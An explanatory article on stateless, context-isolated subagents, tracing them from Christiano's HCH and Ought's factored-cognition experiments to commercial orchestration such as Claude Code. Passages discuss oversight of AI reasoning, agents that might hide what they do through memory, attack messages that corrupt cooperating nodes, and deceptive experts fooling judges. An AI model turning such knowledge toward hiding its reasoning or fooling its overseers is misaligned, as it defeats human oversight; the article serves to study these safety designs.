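# Stateless, context-isolated subagents in factored cognition and agent orchestration

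## What does it mean for a subagent to be stateless and context-isolated?

A subagent is a run of a language model that receives one part of a larger task and returns a result. The orchestrator, which can be another model or an ordinary program, splits the task, starts the subagents and combines their results. A subagent is stateless if it keeps nothing from one job to the next, so anything it needs from an earlier job must be passed in again. It is context-isolated if it sees only its own instructions and material, not the rest of the task or the other components' work.

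Designs of this sort have two separate origins. In the 2010s, some AI safety researchers asked whether many people could solve a hard problem by each making a small contribution while seeing only a fragment of it. The best-known example is Paul Christiano's thought experiment HCH. Commercial systems later arrived at much the same design because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

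### Weights, window and run

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model has learned about French grammar or contract law is stored in these weights, which don't change in ordinary use. The only other place for information is the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. It includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer that the model is writing. Its size is measured in tokens, fragments of roughly four characters. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

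*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the model as a function, p_θ(y | x), in which the weights θ and the input text x determine the probability of every possible continuation y. The formula has no term for earlier conversations or for other copies of the model running at the same time. An earlier exchange can affect the answer only if some piece of software includes it in x.

Chat applications hide this by resending the conversation with every message. When a user types a third message, the application sends it with the first two and their answers, and the model reads the whole exchange again. Anthropic's programming guide, *Using the Messages API*, says to send the full history every time. A programmer can also write the earlier answers by hand, and the model will continue from those. OpenAI likewise calls each text request "independent and stateless". Both companies also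 offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input when a programmer chains responses this way.

Most features marketed as "memory" work the same way. The model writes a note, the application saves it, and in a later session the application inserts it into the context window before the user's first message. Persistent memory is a store like this one, which outlives the job and which later jobs can read.

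Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares a stateless model to a patient with dense anterograde amnesia, who can do simple office work from written instructions but never learns the job. Herd thinks such a worker is hard to employ and expects developers to supply the missing memory. Some developers are trying to build that memory into the model itself. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes an architecture that updates its core memory while it runs, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes a separate phase that would move what a model has picked up in its context window into longer-lasting parameters. For such models, θ in the formula above would have to change with use, which it does not do in the commercial interfaces described here.

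A subagent that is stateless between jobs still accumulates state during each job. Its run starts from a brief, meaning the instructions and material that a component receives at the start of its job, and usually takes many calls to the model. When the model outputs a request for a file, for example, the software appends the file to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model produces a final answer. Because the text accumulates during the run, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) can call agents "stateful" without contradicting anything above. When the job ends, the accumulated text is discarded, and the next job starts from a new brief.

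### Memory over time and sight of others

Both properties depend on what the software puts into x. A component is stateless if x contains nothing from its own earlier jobs, and isolated if x contains nothing from other components' work or the wider task. *Context Lake* (2026) describes a model's working context as "ephemeral and instance-bound", meaning that it is lost afterwards and that agents running at the same time can't see it. That is right for a bare model call, which has both limits, but a designer can remove either one without removing the other.

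A firm might use three subagents to check invoices. If each subagent starts every invoice with no memory of earlier ones, but reads the other two's comments on the current invoice, the subagents are stateless but not isolated. An error by one can spread to the others, but it won't carry over to later invoices. If each subagent instead keeps private notes on vendors' habits and reads them before every job, but never sees what the others wrote, the subagents are isolated but not stateless. A mistaken note about a vendor can then affect one subagent's checks for a year, because the other two never see the note and can't correct it.

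### Six ways in which designs differ

"Stateless and isolated" is therefore shorthand for several design choices, and most real designs are strict on some and lax on others. Six of these choices matter most. The examples come from two systems. One is a question-answering system that used people in place of models, which Ought, a non-profit, presented in a May 2018 talk on its Factored Cognition project. The other is Claude Code, a programming tool whose subagent settings Anthropic documents individually.

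1. Memory between jobs. A Claude Code subagent normally starts fresh, but one setting gives it a directory of notes that survives across conversations, and the software loads the opening of the main notes file into each new run.
2. Sight of other components' work. This can range from nothing, through the finished answers of others, to everything. Claude Code has a variant called a fork, which starts with a copy of the entire conversation that launched it.
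3. Knowledge of the overall goal. A subagent that counts late deliveries may or may not know that its count will decide a contract. A designer can tell it the goal and still show it nobody else's work.
4. Size of the brief and of the answer. Most questions and answers in Ought's examples run to a sentence or two. Ought also let people pass pointers, references to a larger text that the recipient can open, since otherwise nobody could ask about a whole book. A one-line brief with a pointer in it can thus reach a great deal of material.
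5. Time or steps allowed. Ought suggested about 15 minutes for each question. Claude Code lets the designer cap a subagent's turns, and labels the result as partial if the subagent reaches the cap.
6. What a component can write that others can read. Beyond the answer itself, this covers shared files, messages and databases. A Claude Code subagent works by default in the same directory as the conversation that started it, and some subagents can send messages to others by name.

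The last of these is easy to overlook. A subagent may have a clean context window but share a folder with five other subagents. It is then isolated only as long as none of them leaves anything in the folder for the others.

None of the six affects the model's weights. By default, a Claude Code subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that launched it, so an orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of the same model. Two copies that read the same text assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, so they tend to misread it in the same ways, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models. Every copy also has any habits or aims that training left in the weights, however little its brief contains. A designer can assign different models to different subagents, but this doesn't change what each subagent can remember or see.

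### Two suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer buys packaging from two firms, Arden and Brook, and wants to keep only one. Three years of contracts, delivery logs and emails come to 130,000 tokens for each supplier. The manufacturer's production log, which shows what a late delivery costs, adds 40,000. The total is 300,000 tokens, a little less than the length of *Moby-Dick*.

A single agent would open Arden's records, then Brook's, then the production log, adding each file to the text already in its window. A 200,000-token window would fill up about halfway through Brook's file. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the text so far with a summary and continues without some of the detail. A million-token window avoids this, but the model still may not make good use of all the text in it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in such systems, cites findings that models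 underuse material in the middle of a long context. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

The other way is to give an orchestrator three subagents. Anthropic's rule of thumb for its research system is two to four subagents for a direct comparison, with 10 to 15 tool calls each. Its engineers found that every brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Without these, subagents repeated one another's searches or left gaps. Here the orchestrator might ask each subagent for a 500-word answer.

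| Component | Sees | Returns | Loses when its job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Its brief and Arden's records | Arden's prices and late deliveries | The records, its reasoning, every lead it dropped |
| Subagent 2 | Its brief and Brook's records | Brook's prices and late deliveries | The same, for Brook |
| Subagent 3 | Its brief and the production log | An estimate of what one late delivery costs | The log and its working |
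| Orchestrator | The user's question, its own plan, three short answers | A recommendation | Its window, except for anything it has saved |

The orchestrator reads about 2,000 tokens of answers, whereas the single agent had to read 300,000, and no subagent comes close to filling its context window. The subagent that reads Arden's file never sees the boastful letter from Brook's sales department, so the letter cannot influence how it reads the file.

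Suppose that in February of the second year Brook ran out of stock, and the manufacturer moved its orders to Arden at two days' notice. Arden then delivered late for most of March. Subagent 1 truthfully reports 11 late deliveries, nine of them in March. Subagent 2 truthfully reports three, leaving out the February orders because Brook cancelled them and so never delivered them late. The orchestrator recommends Brook. An agent with both files in its context could have noticed that Brook's shortage caused Arden's delays, although it might have missed this too if it had compacted Arden's file into a one-page summary. The orchestrator could have asked for every interruption with its dates, but it had no particular reason to. If it later investigates March, it can start a new subagent, which will have to go through Arden's records from the beginning.

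### Where the state goes

The system as a whole still keeps a plan, a list of finished jobs, and three answers. These stay in the orchestrator's context window during the work, and a careful design also saves them to disk. Anthropic's research system saves the lead agent's plan to external memory at the start, because the plan might be lost if the agent's window overflows. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such arrangements, lists open files, partial plans and checkpoints among the things that are lost when a window resets unless a program has saved a copy elsewhere.

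Ought's system has the same division, with all the state kept in a tree of workspaces. It treats the person who answers a question as a "stateless map from contexts to actions". The person sees a frozen snapshot of a workspace and takes one action, such as asking a sub-question. The software then produces two new snapshots: the old workspace with a reference to the sub-question added, and an empty workspace where somebody else will answer it. As the tree grows, the answer at its root draws on more and more work without anyone having to remember any of it.

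Operators may still have the information a subagent loses. Anthropic stores a transcript of each Claude Code subagent for 30 days by default, and the software can reload most of these transcripts so that the subagent continues with its full history in its context window. Whether such a subagent is stateless depends on whether anyone resumes it.

### The trade

Ought wanted stateless workers because they are easier to supervise. It argued that putting a different person in every workspace, with a short time limit, guarantees that no hidden state builds up over time, since anything that influences a later step has to pass through a question or an answer that somebody can read. Herd argues that an agent that remembers its solutions gets better at its work, but can also accumulate beliefs its developers never intended or learn to hide what it does. On this view, erasing the agent's memory after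 each job removes one way a well-behaved model might drift. Builders of commercial systems care more about focus, since a subagent with one file in its context window has less to distract it.

Isolated subagents can miss facts that matter only in combination, because those facts may be split between two briefs. One subagent may also repeat work that another has already done. Anthropic's engineers, who had good reason to like the design, wrote in 2025 that it was poorly suited to tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because the argument about hidden state assumes that information passes between subagents only through questions and answers, which is false if they share a folder.

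## Why did factored cognition and HCH deny their components memory and context?

Christiano and Ought kept each worker's job short and narrow because they wanted to know whether humans could stay in charge of reasoning that is too long and too hard for any one human to follow. They were not trying to save room in a context window, since their workers were people, or models that had learned to imitate people, and a person with enough time can read a long file.

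### The definition of HCH

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that he first put online in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Let H(Q, M) stand for Hugh's answer to a question Q when he may consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

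HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. Like the formula for a language model, this one has no term for earlier questions or for what other copies are doing. A copy of Hugh who gets a question about a lemma doesn't know which theorem the lemma is for, unless whoever asked included that in the question. The definition itself makes every copy stateless and context-isolated.

In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. The person at the top can ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and add the answers to get 1,761,669. Whoever works out 300 × 5,019 can split it again, and nobody below the top needs to know that the original problem involved 351.

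Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy does any work, and the equation reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any answer satisfies. Another commenter, cousin_it, raised a worse case, an answer that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer, which would also satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that the definition has a whole class of solutions unless the chains of questions end somewhere, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Ought's practical fix is to give each question a budget of calls. The person answering can use some of them and divides the rest among the sub-questions.

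Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, so he also defined buildable versions. In one, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting the same kind of prediction. This version can't be more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable.

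### What strong HCH restores

In basic HCH, every consultation is one question and one answer. If the answer is unclear, Hugh has to ask a new copy and explain everything again. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, a variant that allows extended exchanges and lets one copy refer another to a particular copy.

Ought calls the mechanism "internal dialog". Hugh creates a copy and gets a reference to it, say @1. When he sends a message to @1, he receives a reply and a new reference, @2, which stands for the same copy after the exchange. If he sends a follow-up to @2, the copy remembers the first message. He can also include @2 in a message to somebody else, who can then question that copy directly. In the packaging example, an orchestrator with this mechanism could have gone back to the subagent that had just read Arden's records and asked it what happened in March.

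The restored memory stays inside one conversation. The reference @1 still exists after @2 is created, and it still points to a copy that has received no messages. Hugh could send the same message to @1 fifty times, and none of the replies would affect the others. Ought liked this property because each copy's duty is simply to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked. If a copy could change something that distant branches of the tree also read, its duty would be much less clear. Some accounts of strong HCH add a shared memory that all copies can read and write, which brings this difficulty back.

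Real people can't be rewound to an earlier state, so Ought gave each message to a different worker and relied on the written workspace to bring that worker up to date. Anything the previous worker knew but didn't write down was lost.

### Short jobs produce usable training data

Christiano and Ought both planned to use people in these trees temporarily, to provide demonstrations from which a model would learn to do a node's job.

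In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes replies from Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano limited his simulated people to a day of work because nobody could collect enough labelled examples of people working for a month. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can produce 8,000 examples of a 15-minute job, but only 12 of a month-long one.

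Memory would also make the training examples incomplete. Ought wanted to record what each person saw and did at each step. If the person also relied on a memory from yesterday, the record would omit part of the reason for the action, and a model trained on it would lack information it needed to predict that action. One-sentence questions help too, because the same ones come up more often and a model has less to interpret.

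### Small steps can be supervised

Most machine learning rewards a system for its results, such as winning at Go, but trainers don't choose the reasoning that produces them. Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning itself. If a person has endorsed every step, a bad outcome can come about only through a series of endorsed steps. Ought said this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than judging results alone.

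Yudkowsky attacked this inference from the steps to the whole. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom understands the whole system. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following written rules. The man may have firm views about food, but they can't influence a restaurant order he doesn't know he is writing. Similarly, a decent person who carries out one step of a calculation can't steer it toward good ends if he doesn't know what it is for.

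Christiano agreed that well-behaved parts don't guarantee a well-behaved whole. He argued that systems go wrong because something in them is optimising for the wrong thing. He proposed starting with weak agents that don't do this, combining them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeating the process. Christiano acknowledged that people disagreed about whether the second step is possible. He attributed the disagreement to different views of how far thinking can be divided up, and hoped that experiments would settle it.

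Ought's partial remedy restores some context. A command called "reflect" lets a person turn the whole tree of questions and answers into an object that others can inspect, which would help with failures that no single step reveals. But each inspector also sees only a little. Ought conceded that a group too weak to solve a complex problem in small pieces may, for the same reasons, be too weak to find the faults in its own tree.

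### Short messages leave less room for an attack

Christiano also worried about attacks, which could happen even if everyone in the tree means well. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, such as blackmail, a misleading argument, or a text that exploits a quirk in how the reader's mind works. A corrupted node could copy the harmful text into its answer, where the node above would read it. The more nodes a tree has, the more likely one of them is to encounter such a text.

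Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He hopes to achieve this by having the group break a complicated query into simpler pieces. If no agent reads the whole query, an attack that depends on the whole query being read will fail.

High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight differ in how simple the pieces must be. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much ordinary text as they can in a period of between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a small fixed set, and passes everything else along by pointer without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of about 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of seven or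 eight words.

A large project could write down the overseer's response to every message in a set of 10⁸ and check the list, which would take about 830 working years at a minute per entry. No project could check 10³⁰ entries.

A person who sees two words at a time can't use most of what they know. A translator, for example, relies on a feel for the language that she could never write out as rules, and she has to see the sentence to use it. Christiano's workaround, meta-execution, replaces each person's decision with a tree of people who work on it through pointers. In Ought's illustration, one of them might open the question and find only a pointer to the first word and another to the remaining words. Opening the first pointer gives a letter and a pointer to the remaining letters. The group can handle a question this way without any member reading it. By this point the model would be learning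 a procedure that people had worked out in advance and written down in tiny steps, rather than learning how people reason. Ought expected the right message length to be at least slightly greater than the sentence or two in its examples.

Short messages also protect only the individual reader. Ought points out that its system can run any computer program, so thousands of uncorrupted people could together carry out a harmful one. Christiano also accepted that "we're back to square one" if well-meaning agents end up implementing a dangerous optimiser.

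### The factored cognition hypothesis

These precautions are useful only if the tree can solve hard problems. Ought used "factored cognition" to name the question of whether complex thinking can be broken into relatively small, meaningful pieces. The hypothesis is that it can. In Ought's version, a large group whose members each spend at most 15 minutes and see only their own question would match one person working over a long time on essentially all important tasks. Ought also asked whether a big enough tree could reach almost any level of ability.

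Each sub-question's text and pointers must include everything the answerer needs, because the answerer remembers and sees nothing else. "What is 300 × 5,019?" can be answered on its own, but a useful answer to "Is this clause unusual?" depends on the rest of the contract, the industry, and which side is asking. Factored cognition is therefore difficult partly because whoever writes a sub-question has to know what matters to a problem they haven't yet solved.

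Since the system can run any program, it has the machinery to solve any problem, but it is unclear whether people with 15 minutes each can find the right program. Ought suggested using the tree to find it too. The first sub-question would be which approach suits the problem, and the second would be what result that approach gives. With a bigger budget, answering the first can become a research project in itself.

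Ought chose test problems that it thought the method was likely to struggle with. They included puzzles that people solve in the shower after a night's sleep, exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook, and checking politicians' claims, where readers tend to form an overall impression that they find hard to put into words.

### What a tree costs

Suppose every node asks ten sub-questions and the tree has four levels below the root. The number of nodes is

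1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

At 15 minutes each, this comes to about 2,778 hours of human time, or nearly 17 months of full-time work, for a single question. If 10,000 people were available and every node sent out its ten questions at once, the answer could arrive in about 75 minutes, but the total hours would be the same. A fifth level would raise the total to 27,778 hours. If one node in a thousand gets its answer wrong, the four-level tree will contain about 11 wrong answers, and one near the root can make the final answer wrong.

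The simplest way to save work is a cache, which stores each person's action along with what the person saw and reuses the action when the same thing comes up again. This is safe because the workers are stateless. If their actions depended on what they remembered, an identical question might deserve a different response. Pointers make the cache more useful. When someone decides what to do with a list without opening it, Ought notes, the software can reuse that decision for any list. A cache also reduces the repeated work that isolation causes. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Vaniver observed that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. A cache lets the system reuse the first proof, even though no worker remembers it.

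Training a model to imitate single steps would help more, but Ought thought that even 90% automation wouldn't be enough for a tree that grows exponentially. In the example above, if a model handles nine nodes in ten, people still have to handle about 1,111, as many as in a tree with one level fewer, so adding one level cancels the gain. Ought concluded that a model must replace entire subtrees.

Distillation is the proposed way to do this. In the talk's example, a person starts with two assistants, who are also people. The trainers collect many questions with the group's answers and train a model to give such answers directly. Copies of this model then replace the assistants, so each assistant can now do what the whole first group did. The trainers repeat this with the new group, and after n rounds the model should approximate a tree whose size grows like 2ⁿ. In the tree of 11,111 nodes,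 a model that could replace everything below the root would leave one person with 15 minutes of work and ten calls to the model. Ought warned that imitation alone wouldn't be enough, that the training methods of May 2018 weren't good enough either, and that some subjects almost certainly couldn't be distilled efficiently.

Distillation also weakens the case for small steps. The model learns to reproduce the tree's answers, but Ought said it doesn't reproduce the individual steps, so the reasoning is again hidden inside a neural network. Ought hoped to check the network with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network is computing from its internal workings. The distilled version of factored cognition would need those tools to be good, however carefully its designers had isolated the original workers.

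### Can many short-lived workers replace one long education?

The most serious theoretical objection is that some expertise takes one person years to develop, and that no chain of short jobs can replace it. Ought raised a version of this objection with the textbook exercise. A student halfway through the book has solved dozens of easier problems and acquired habits and intuitions along the way. A group of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace these with something written, and Ought said it wasn't entirely clear how.

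Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and cease to exist after one day. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. He picked it because it has no everyday metaphor. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he saw no comparable shortcut that would let someone without calculus design anything with this method. Such agents could still invent it by mechanically operating a larger intelligence that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not carry over to that intelligence.

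Christiano replied that running the experiment was the way to settle this, although inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. In the comments on Christiano's own post, cousin_it had asked him what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and would use some three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that its abilities were "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, provided that people could pass pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. His guess is weak evidence. cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like, but the thread ended without an answer from Christiano.

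Christiano made a better argument in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. He asked one sceptic whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, couldn't equal one scientist who thinks for a year. Research on a hard problem involves several possible approaches, each with its own constraints, hypotheses and observations, and different people can take these on. Dividing the work this way can be hugely wasteful and still succeed, because 100,000 weeks is more than 1,900 years. The sceptic conceded this for scientists with a week each, but not for scientists with ten minutes each, because a newcomer has to absorb what the others have found before adding to it. If that takes a day or two, someone with a week has several days left to contribute, but someone with ten minutes runs out of time before catching up.

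Christiano answered that nobody needs to absorb all of it. One person can handle condition A and another condition B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both A and B" without having either in mind. He claimed that anything people can formalise, including calculus, can be divided among many people in this way, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the answer faster. This seems right for checking a proof but is less convincing for choosing what to prove, where working without intuition may be too slow even for a very large tree.

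Skills that nobody has formalised are harder to deal with. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, with what he calls a "tight impossibility argument". Suppose years of practice have given someone an ability they can use only when they see the kind of input they practised on. A worker who sees that input in fragments can't use the ability at all. Christiano granted this. The group would have to learn the skill again, and from fresh data if the skill depends on facts about the world. He didn't regard this as fatal, because he had never expected the tree to inherit what its workers happened to know. He needed a group able to learn whatever can be learned from the data. His position is consistent, but it gives up the easy benefit of employing experts and leaves open whether people without the training could get as far.

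*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the objection to a real person. Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician, once heard a puzzle about house numbers and immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he had known the answer would be a continued fraction and had asked himself which one. Other mathematicians have since verified most of his nearly 3,900 results. The post argues that although explicit verbal steps are adequate for verifying these results, there is no reason to expect such steps to reproduce the intuition that found them. This would matter for oversight because Christiano wanted HCH to know everything that the system it supervises knows, and that system might think as Ramanujan did.

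One commenter suggested that HCH could take such a system apart, learn how it works and reason in the same way, but doubted that this would be quick, since the effort might grow far faster than the size of the system. Another reader of the post thought Ramanujan's mind was less exceptional than the stories suggest, so a process able to imitate today's Fields medallists could imitate him too. That reply is weak, because the medallists also spent years learning mathematics.

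In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano suggested that the group could account for sudden insight by generating many candidate ideas and testing each one, which replaces the problem of having the insight with the problem of recognising it. He also saw that a search through enough candidates may turn up one that fools the people testing them, so the method is only as good as their resistance to the kind of attack that short messages were supposed to prevent.

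In the same discussion, Christiano predicted that people could learn to break up even a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation, and that good demonstrations would appear within a year or two. Two years later, a reader returned to ask whether they had appeared. Christiano said that work on easier questions of the same kind was making reasonable progress, though much more slowly than he had hoped.

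## What happened when people had to work without shared context?

Christiano hoped that experiments would settle how far people can divide up hard thinking. Ought ran a series between September 2018 and the end of 2019, with people doing all the work that models might one day do. The series had three lines of experiment: Mosaic, Relay and factored evaluation, which took two forms. Each withheld something different from the participants.

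| Experiment | What one person saw | Limit on that person | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, late 2018 | One question from a tree, with whatever the asker included | Usually 90 seconds | SAT reading questions |
| Relay, autumn 2018 | The whole problem and all earlier notes and code | 10 minutes | Programming puzzles |
| Judging game, 2019 | Two rival answers and the experts' evidence | 650 characters | Music reviews |
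| Claim trees, published January 2020 | One step of an argument | Roughly 400 to 600 characters | Film reviews |

In principle, Relay's players came to each problem with no memory of it, but they could read everything that earlier players had written. They were therefore stateless but not context-isolated, and the results are better evidence about the effects of short jobs than about those of missing context.

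### Mosaic: reading questions in 90-second pieces

Mosaic was a web application that let several people work on Ought's tree of workspaces at once. In November and December, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. In all but one session, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Every session except the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace, which is a tenth of the 15 minutes Ought had suggested in May.

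A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took groups without shared context at least one to two hours, or roughly twelve times as long. Ought doesn't specify whether this is elapsed time or everyone's time added together. If it is elapsed time, the total labour was several times greater still. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

The time goes into recovering context that a single reader would already have. Suppose the question is why an author mentions a failed harvest. Someone who has just read the passage may know at once. In a tree, one person asks what the previous paragraph is about, a second reads it and writes a summary, and a third compares the summary with the sentence about the harvest. If the summary left out the relevant phrase, the third person has to ask again, and whoever answers starts without any context.

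The 90-second limit made people split questions up, but it also made them frantic, which Ought suspected made the problem harder than necessary. A time limit restricts both how much a person can read and how long they can think about it, but the argument for isolation depends only on restricting how much they read. Ought therefore came to prefer character limits, such as 400 characters (about 70 words) in and out of each workspace. Someone can think about 70 words for 20 minutes without learning anything more about the rest of the task.

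Ought also added "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. An oracle directly answers branches of the tree that look certain to succeed, because the experimenters would learn little from watching people work through them. The other participants work on the doubtful branches. For example, a question about an author's tone might lead to two sub-questions, what "sanguine" means and whether the last paragraph is ironic. An oracle can supply the definition so that the others can spend their time on the irony. A tree finished with an oracle's help shows that isolated workers could have done the whole job only if the experimenters were right that the skipped branches were easy.

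The sessions needed more coordination than Ought had planned for. Ought had intended a person to decide who should work on which workspace next, but this proved too difficult, so a scheduling program took over. The participants also lacked settled norms on matters such as whether someone with time left in a subtree's budget should use it up or hand it back. Ought concluded that it wanted a mostly fixed group who could get better at splitting questions from one session to the next. They would still work on each question without remembering earlier work on it.

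At the end of 2018, Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but they hadn't yet done so. It also thought that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem. That seems right, since an SAT passage contains nearly everything a reader needs, and one person can answer the question in a few minutes.

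### Relay: ten minutes each on a shared puzzle

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, came up with the idea for Relay because he wanted to know how much slower people become when they have to work in ten-minute pieces. Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the experiment for Ought. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require a mathematical insight and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, then made notes and wrote code in a shared document and editor. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

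Ought's December 2018 update counts 98 users, 281 turns and about 47 hours of work. A later count by the project's leaders gives 103 programmers and 48 hours. In both counts, the players began 40 problems and solved four.

The leaders estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The relay averaged about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem (281 turns on 40 problems). But only 25 of the problems got five turns or more, so many chains stopped before they had used as much time as a single person might have needed. The result of four out of 40 therefore makes the method look worse than it was.

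Results varied by problem. On Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and had the answer after three turns, or at most 30 minutes. Seven people made real progress on Empty Chairs in up to 70 minutes but didn't finish. A Scoop of Blancmange took 13 turns, or up to 130 minutes, and ended with an answer that was off by about a hundred-millionth of a unit, which the website doesn't accept. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and didn't reach a solution. At ten minutes each, they could have spent up to 6 hours and 50 minutes on it, more than four times the top of the solo range.

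A single faulty line probably contributed to that last failure. The program recorded which digits a number contained, and the line wrongly set the entry for the first digit to "False". The error was still there when the 41st player finished. The problem and the code were too large for anyone to understand in ten minutes well enough to find it. Somebody working alone could have made the same mistake, but they would have known the code by the second hour and could have spent the third looking for the error.

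One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. Finding a bug, however, often requires knowledge of both the puzzle and the program.

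Some players learned to write for their successors. They restated the problem in simpler terms, added tests for finished parts, and kept a list that separated tasks that were ready to do from tasks that were still too vague. On one problem, players spent several whole turns tidying the notes. Ought found that people usually needed a few attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and started making the work easier for the next person.

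The low number of solutions is hard to interpret, because Ought knew that some players could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. Most players also didn't know each other, so nobody could be sure that earlier code was sound. Ought moved to fixed teams for this reason, as it had with Mosaic.

### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge experts' answers. It calls dividing up the judging *factored evaluation*. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that if an expert or a trained model can already give a good answer, there is little point in reproducing it through a huge tree of beginners. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Judging suits machine learning better too. A model can copy a demonstration, but the demonstration doesn't show which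 of two imperfect copies is better. A judge's preference does, so a trainer can use it as a reward.

Oracles had already brought the experiments close to this design. Once the oracles answer the easy branches, someone has to choose which remaining branches to expand. An obvious candidate is an adversary who wins by finding a place where the method fails.

In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic at the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer, one honest and one meant to deceive. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each produced two more rival answers for a new judge to choose between by the same process. A branch of questions ended only when a judge decided without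 asking anything.

If every judge used all six questions, there would be 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sub-questions within three levels. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants, and never reached a decision at the root. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agree to dispute a single path and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This makes the tree short enough to finish, but the honest expert has to pick a path on which the deception will be exposed.

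Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win, but many tactics suited only the rules of this game or the habits of music critics. The better ideas included asking the experts how probable each answer was and what procedure the judge should follow, but none seemed sufficient. Even trained participants misread things, so Ought planned to give the same job to several people and let them vote. In October 2019, it wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reading questions.

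### One step of an argument at a time

The last experiment, which Ought described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020, was smaller and produced the most precise numbers. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations, and another might see the main claim and have to assume that all the subclaims were true.

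Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. Depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims linking the quotations to the claim. The experts made 51 of these claim trees, and 49 of them had at least four judgments for every step. The 49 depth-2 trees contained 207 steps. Across all depths, Ought collected 2,722 judgments, each with a written explanation.

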